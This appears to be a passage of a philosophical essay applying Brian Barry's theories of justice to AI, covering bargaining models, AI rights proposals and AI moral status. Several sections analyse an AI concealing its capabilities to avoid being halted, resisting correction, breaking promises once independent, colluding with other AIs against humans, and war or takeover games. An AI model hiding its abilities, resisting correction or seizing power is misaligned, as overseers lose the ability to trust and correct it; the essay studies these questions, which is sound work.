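With x_h at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so the trend matters more than the exact numbers. The trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals can always use more resources. In simulations where the AI was highly independent and humans were in a weak position, the median alignment needed was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals rose with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not.

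An AI that does not care about humans at all has no reason to support them, even if AI makes the economy so large that doing so would take very little of its output. The model partly supports the idea that this share would shrink. If human productivity rises from 5 to 50 while κ rises from 10 to 100, x_h falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. But Mohseni doubts that technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need without limit.

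Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that does not need humans also has less reason to harm them. This is right if the AI can get what it wants while leaving humans with everything they had before. The argument is less reassuring if people also value the power to correct the AI, since even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction.

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law instead. He argued in 2009 that sharing a legal system with AI matters more than sharing values, and that humans could then live like retired people on the income from what they own. Pensioners today can't defend their savings by force either, and they mostly keep them. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If AIs enforce it, their attitude to humans matters, and if the restraint is built into each AI, it is a form of alignment. Hanson's suggestion would be stronger if AIs needed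 the same law to keep the peace among themselves. But Eriksson's objection to Vanderschraaf would then apply, because humans are easy to identify, and AIs could choose a legal system that protected every AI but no humans.

### Agreements made before power shifts

Humans might do better to settle the terms early, while they can still halt the development of more independent AI. In an example adapted from Mohseni, humans hold 60% of resources with a productivity of 3, while an AI with capability 2 produces 0.8 units from the rest. If development continues, human productivity will rise to 10 and the AI's capability to 100. Humans would then be as well off with 18% of resources as they are now with 60%. If the AI promised them 25%, they would gain, and the AI would produce 75 units instead of 0.8. But once the AI was independent, it could break the promise and produce 100. Humans who foresee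 this will halt development, although both sides would do better if the promise were credible.

This revives Barry's complaint that the motive for making a bargain also gives the parties a reason to break it. Gauthier's reply, that people do best if others trust them, is weak here because an independent AI doesn't need human trust. The reply also depends on people being able to recognise those who mean to cheat. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, provided that hiding it takes little effort and is hard to detect. A well-aligned AI would have the same reason, so concealment isn't evidence of bad intentions.

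Partial alignment does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, which covers a range of possible later conditions, humans halted development at a loss to both sides in 65% of cases when the alignment parameter α was 0, and in 86% when it was 0.8. The better-aligned AI gave humans such good terms at first that they had more to lose by continuing. These halts disappeared only once α passed about 0.995.

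An early agreement could still help if it created arrangements that continued to bind the AI later. Mohseni therefore recommends making them while humans have leverage, but notes that they would have to restrain an AI that may learn to outwit the enforcers.

Even well-aligned AIs might not last without enforcement. An AI that leaves a fifth of its resources to humans has less to grow with than an uncaring one that leaves them nothing. If AIs spread in proportion to what they keep, the uncaring ones will take over unless penalties take more than a fifth of their resources on average. If monitors catch only half of them, the penalty must exceed two fifths. As in Vanderschraaf's game, punishment can sustain sharing with those who can't retaliate, but only if somebody keeps punishing. When AIs monitor one another, detection gets worse as the uncaring ones multiply, and past a certain point the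 uncaring ones take over.

### When the owners of AI no longer need other people

All this assumes that AI systems have goals of their own. If AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. Mohseni reports that Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation would remove this reason. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their 2025 essays on "the intelligence curse", named after the resource curse of countries that depend on oil. Governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and Mohseni suggests that institutions that don't need human work could also become less accountable to people.

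Some people may keep their leverage much longer than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other inputs that an AI still needs. This group stays above its pre-AI baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when θ is only 0.5. The gap results from assuming that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. This assumption is plausible if members of the majority can easily replace one another.

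On the exclusion argument, people would have no claims of justice against the owners of AI if the owners neither needed nor feared them. Justice as impartiality implies that these people would keep all the claims they had before, because those claims never depended on their being useful. None of these writers on AI uses Barry's terms, so this too is an inference. These people could also ask for more than their old standard of living. Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline because it fits the hope that AI will leave humans better off, and says that a standard of fair division might give different results. If the owners became a thousand times richer and everyone else became 1% richer, both groups would be above the baseline. Barry would still ask whether the majority could reasonably reject the arrangement, and the owners seem to have no defence of it except that they were able to impose it.

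But the claims bind only agents with the agreement motive. Human owners may well have it to some degree, as most people do.

Under Barry's standard, an AI with goals of its own would also have to care whether it could justify its conduct to humans. A high α does not supply this motive, because α measures concern for how well humans do, and an AI might care about that a great deal while ignoring their objections to the way it runs their lives.

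### Building a standard of agreement into AI

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should base their decisions on what the people affected would agree to under ideal conditions. A system would estimate that agreement, using shortcuts when a full estimate would take too many resources. It could consult the people concerned, simulate a negotiation between them, consider what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or apply an existing rule.

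They measure the ideal by the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains over what they would get without cooperation. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of this product, minus a penalty for the resources the method uses. A long simulation is worth running only if it is likely to improve the result by more than this penalty.

The researchers first wrote 130 cases to develop their prompts. To test the idea, they then wrote 120 easy and 120 hard cases of the kind an AI agent might meet. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. In one, an AI has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when nobody can reach the collaborator. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit, and only a little. The researchers gave four models four kinds of prompt: answer directly, apply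 rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between rules and bargaining based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

All the models did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, applying rules used little computation but often gave the wrong answer, while simulated bargaining was nearly always right but used the most computation. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. However, the researchers decided the right answers themselves by asking what a bargain for mutual benefit would produce, so simulating such a bargain could be expected to score well. The hard cases are also weak evidence about the treatment of powerless people, because the person whom the rule normally protects benefits when the AI breaks it, and Barry's two theories would usually agree about such cases. The models also followed prompts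 that specified how to reason, so their answers are no evidence that they would keep an agreement that conflicted with their own goals.

In the case of the 10 units, where the fallbacks are 6 and 0, the two theories give different results. An 8-2 split gives each party a gain of 2, and the product of the gains is 4, the highest possible. A 7-3 split gives gains of 1 and 3, with a product of only 3. If the stronger party's fallback is 10, no split benefits both parties, so the formula yields no recommendation. As it stands, the formula belongs with justice as mutual advantage. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements that rest on coercion, deception or manipulation, and in one of their shortcuts they suggest weighting everyone's welfare equally as a reasonable default. They also mention Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection as an alternative to mutual benefit. A designer could use the same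 methods to pursue either ideal, but would have to decide whether to accept the parties' fallbacks as given.

This choice also divides commentators on the psychological theory behind the proposal. *Resource rational contractualism*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with 27 commentaries, suggests that human moral thinking approximates the results of idealized bargaining. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates contractarianism, which derives morality from self-interest, with contractualism, which derives it from what people can justify to one another. These correspond closely to Barry's two theories. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, add that a full theory of moral thinking must address whether existing distributions of resources and power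 are just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory cannot easily explain people's judgements about animals and future generations, neither of which can bargain with us.

The proposal closest to Barry's view comes from Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the paper on AI alignment. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* suggests a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, both to find principles for AI and to guide its moral reasoning. To help people with nothing to offer, this deliberation must count their objections whether or not anyone would gain by dealing with them.

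Human judgements do not clearly favour either ideal. In experiments with about 3,000 Americans, the psychologists Arthur Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman found that people take bargaining power into account. In one case, described in The Psychologist, either George or Brian must spend a day driving to the other's office to complete a business deal. George's business is at risk without the deal, while Brian could easily make a similar one with someone else. Participants thought it more appropriate for George to make the journey.

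On the other side, Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios in which Nash's theory identifies a rational outcome. Over 80% judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, as did the largest group of respondents in the other. Two scenarios cannot show how often people reject such bargains, but they do show that a solution can maximize the Nash product and still seem wrong to most people. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that people let power influence their moral judgments when they see an interaction as bargaining, and otherwise often prefer equal shares. If so, people could consistently think that George should do the driving and that someone whose work no employer needs should have as much to eat as anyone else.

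## AI systems as possible holders of claims of justice

Under the first of Barry's two theories, justice as mutual advantage, an AI system's claims depend on whether it can help or harm us enough that we gain by making an agreement with it. Under the second, justice as impartiality, its power is irrelevant and its claims depend on whether it has moral status, meaning that it counts morally for its own sake. Barry applied neither theory to AI, so the comparison below is an inference, and it assumes for now that impartiality can extend beyond human beings.

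| | The system has moral status | The system has no moral status |
|---|---|---|
| It can bargain with us | Both theories give it claims, but on different terms | Only mutual advantage gives it claims |
| It cannot bargain with us | Only impartiality gives it claims | Neither theory gives it claims |

A spell-checker, which has neither power nor moral status, has no claims of justice under either theory. A powerful AI with moral status has claims under both, but the theories differ on what it may claim. Under mutual advantage its power would earn it better terms, while impartiality would allow humans to ask what justified those terms.

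An AI system gains bargaining power only when it can withhold its work, escape or do damage. Being useful is not enough. Even a chatbot that earns its owner billions has no more bargaining power than a horse if the owner can copy, retrain or delete it at will.

### A powerful system without experience

Carlsmith imagines a system that has no experiences but is worth cooperating with. It strongly "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert, even if it would never find out. On Gauthier's theory, Carlsmith argues, a traveller has the same kind of reason to leave gummy bears at home as to refrain from beating up a homeless man, because the traveller gains from an agreement that forbids both. Carlsmith considers this a fault in the theory, since the man's suffering seems to be the main reason not to beat him, and nobody suffers from the gummy bears.

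A defender of Gauthier could reply that corporations feel nothing either, yet they own property and make binding contracts. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this view, and writes that he could regard aliens as friends of a kind if they had kept an agreement they could have broken, whether or not they were conscious. But cheating a corporation harms its shareholders and employees, while cheating Carlsmith's system may leave nobody worse off.

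In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose protecting humans by giving AIs some of the rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. They argue that the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, as long as the AIs respond to incentives. They have in mind AIs whose goals differ from ours and that might escape our control, but could not be sure of winning a conflict.

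Under current law, an AI is its maker's property. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
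| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and each ends up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if both had been peaceful. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

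A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose that humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, which leaves humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to war, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But this arrangement works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough for both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting the right when doing so left them with less.

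Salib and Goldstein add small exchanges to the game, such as computing power for a vaccine. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a court can enforce it. A single exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

This requires both sides to expect a long future together. The calculation leaves out discounting, which can defeat the argument, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. If every exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total payoff from trade is only 3,000, less than the payoff from attacking. With these payoffs, trade is better only if that chance is below 0.06%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a side that expected trade to end soon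 would have much less reason to keep the peace. A side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, so Salib and Goldstein value legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate.

They do not use Barry's vocabulary, but their argument closely resembles justice as mutual advantage, and the terms of peace would depend on power in the same way. In another of their examples, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war and should accept any larger share in peace. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% and humans 8%. A peaceful agreement would then leave humans with between 8% and 28%.

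Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if an AI needs nothing from humans and can defeat them with almost no loss to itself. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. Their argument, like Noah Smith's, relies on comparative advantage, so it has the limits that Mohseni pointed out.

They would also deny AIs some rights that humans have, including rights to reproduce, improve themselves and keep their activities private, because these could make AIs more dangerous. They acknowledge that AI welfare may eventually matter too, and that they are not offering a complete moral judgement. Under impartiality, an AI with moral status could object to being denied privacy, and humans would owe it an answer even if it were harmless.

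*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) argues that an AI has a reason to hide goals its owner would dislike if the owner can delete or alter it, but that it could pursue those goals openly if it could own property and trade. Even an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better to buy or manufacture them than to steal them and risk deactivation. Barnett also supports AI freedom on moral grounds, because he considers it arbitrary to put human preferences above those of equally sophisticated AIs. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett 2025) contrasts legal freedom for AIs with an approach that treats them as passive recipients of care.

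In a comment on the 2024 essay, Steven Byrnes objected that an AI will look for ways to break any law it would gain by breaking. An AI that can make more paperclips by owning property might make still more by secretly starting a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. AIs that cared nothing for humans could also agree among themselves to take everything humans own. Barnett replied that humans have conflicting preferences too and mostly live in peace, because they usually gain more by cooperating. Byrnes thinks this peace depends heavily on human psychology, since most people badly want to fit in and rarely search for ways to cheat. Property rights would remove one reason for an AI to deceive us, but Byrnes seems right that others would remain. His objection is close to Barry's complaint that justice as mutual advantage is unstable.

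### A sentient system that humans can switch off

Suppose that an AI can feel pleasure and pain, but its owner can switch it off, and it cannot escape, retaliate or refuse to work. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that humans can reliably control, because such systems are too weak for the kind of conflict they want to prevent. Under mutual advantage, this AI has no claims, for the same reason that Hume's weak species had none, and an owner who hurt it for fun would do it no injustice. Under impartiality, its weakness would not justify ignoring its pain.

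In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) considers AIs with a moral psychology like ours. He thinks they would plausibly be persons with much the same moral rights as humans, but would also share our selfishness and weakness of will. If they were far more capable than us, they would be tempted to dominate us. If we prevented this with kill switches or controls on their motives, we could harm them but they could not harm us, and we would be tempted to abuse that power. Either way, humans and AIs would lack rough equality of power, which is one of the circumstances of justice.

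Arvan calls the task of avoiding both outcomes the "new control problem" and doubts that anyone knows how to solve it. Humans could limit the intelligence of AIs, but he asks whether it is just to decide what capacities another person may have. Humans could try to enhance themselves instead, but this might start an arms race. He finds moral objections to two other options, mass surveillance and implants that would make humans and AIs treat each other fairly.

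Arvan describes the circumstances of justice as "plausibly necessary" for justice "given what we know about human motivation". This is a claim about how humans and AIs will behave, and it doesn't imply that the weaker side is owed nothing. Arvan evidently thinks it is owed a great deal, since he calls such domination unjust and the enslavement of AI persons a moral horror.

Some evidence supports the prediction. Salib and Goldstein point out that many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and many consumers will pay little to prevent the suffering. But people also make laws to protect infants and severely disabled people, who cannot defend themselves, so decent treatment is possible even when power is very unequal, though abuse is more likely.

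Peace may also require less equality than Arvan supposes. For Salib and Goldstein, it depends on whether one side would gain more by dominating the other than by trading with it, so a side that could win a conflict might still prefer peace. But this does not help an AI whose owner can get its work without its consent. That AI would have to rely on its owner's conscience, or on laws made by people who cared about justifying their conduct to it.

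### Whether impartiality extends to AI

Barry's premise is that human beings are fundamentally equal, so a follower who wants to include AIs needs a further argument. Schwitzgebel and Garza offer one in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They hold that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. If an AI had all the psychological capacities that matter in humans, being built by engineers out of silicon would not be a relevant difference. Anyone who bases human equality on such capacities should accept this argument. Someone who bases it on membership of our species can reject the argument, but would then also have to exclude Hume's rational creatures.

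In *Distributive Justice and Co-Operation in a World of Humans and Non-Humans*, Coeckelbergh (2009) starts from what humans and non-humans do together rather than from what non-humans are. He takes from Rawls the idea that society is a fair system of cooperation and that principles of justice distribute its benefits and burdens. He argues that cooperation comes in degrees and does not require equal partners. Animals and artificial agents therefore come within the scope of justice to the extent that they cooperate with us. They need not be able to discuss the principles, because the principles can also benefit those who do not choose them.

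This last point is useful because it allows humans to choose rules on behalf of an AI that cannot speak for itself. But cooperation is a poor test if justice is meant to protect the powerless. It would exclude a sentient AI that sits idle in a laboratory, yet could include a navigation app that helps drivers every day but has no experiences. It is also hard to say what the app's fair share would be, since nothing can be good or bad for it.

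Scanlon's 1982 conditions do not require cooperation. Things can clearly go better or worse for the sentient AI, and it has a point of view. It is harder to judge whether its good is similar enough to ours for us to compare the two. For example, switching it off might be like killing it, or more like putting it to sleep if someone can restart it, and deleting one of a thousand identical copies might be like neither. Carlsmith's system does not qualify because it has no point of view.

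Scanlon's 1998 account, which is based on the ability to assess reasons, could reverse both results. The sentient AI would fall outside the account's main scope if it could feel but not reason, while Carlsmith's system might qualify if it could evaluate justifications without having experiences. So a follower of Barry has to base an AI's claims on feeling, on reasoning, or on either one, and power is irrelevant in all three cases.

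Nobody yet knows which AI systems, if any, have experiences. Salib and Goldstein report that philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Some think consciousness is enough, others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and a third group bases moral status on desires or goals. On the third view, even Carlsmith's system might have moral status. Salib and Goldstein also describe disagreement among scientists about consciousness. Some theories emphasise flows of information, others quantum effects in living brains or the body's relation to the world, and some theorists think consciousness is an illusion. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* avoids the question of which AIs have moral status by discussing only those that do.

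Salib and Goldstein think their proposal has an advantage because it depends only on behaviour, which people can observe. But it avoids the uncertainty about whether an AI can feel only for AIs strong enough to bargain. For a weak system, humans would have to weigh the risk of ignoring real suffering against the risk of making sacrifices for a machine that feels nothing. The system's statements about itself are weak evidence, because its makers can train it to protest or to seem content.

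### When makers choose what an AI wants

Makers may also be able to shape what an AI really wants, which causes trouble for both theories. A company that could design its own bargaining partner would build one that had much to lose from disagreement, like Braithwaite's pianist, or one that wanted only to serve the company. Mutual advantage gives no reason to object, since the agreement satisfies both sides. Giving the AI rights to trade and own property would not change this much. Barnett expects that an AI aligned with certain people could donate its income to them, and he counts this in favour of his proposal.

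Impartiality offers more protection, because Scanlon's test depends on whether a being has a reasonable objection, even if it never makes one. A trustee could object on behalf of what Arvan calls "thought-slaves", AIs whose makers have prevented them from complaining. The trustee would have more trouble finding an objection for an AI that sincerely enjoys its work. Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried about human-grade AI "preinstalled with the desire to cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its creators. Serving them would not frustrate this AI's desires. The trustee also cannot easily argue that the AI would have been better off with different desires, because an AI with very different desires might have been a different AI, just as Mary's summer child would have been a different child.

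Bales argues that making AIs into willing servants impairs their autonomy, which is a moral reason not to create them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Schwitzgebel and Garza want human-grade AIs to be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose. An AI with that freedom might come to want something that harms humans. Makers also have to give an AI some starting point, much as parents influence what their children care about, so shaping its desires cannot always be wrong. The objection to shaping them is strongest when makers choose the desires so that the AI will accept treatment they could not otherwise justify, and they cannot then defend that treatment by pointing out that the AI doesn't mind.
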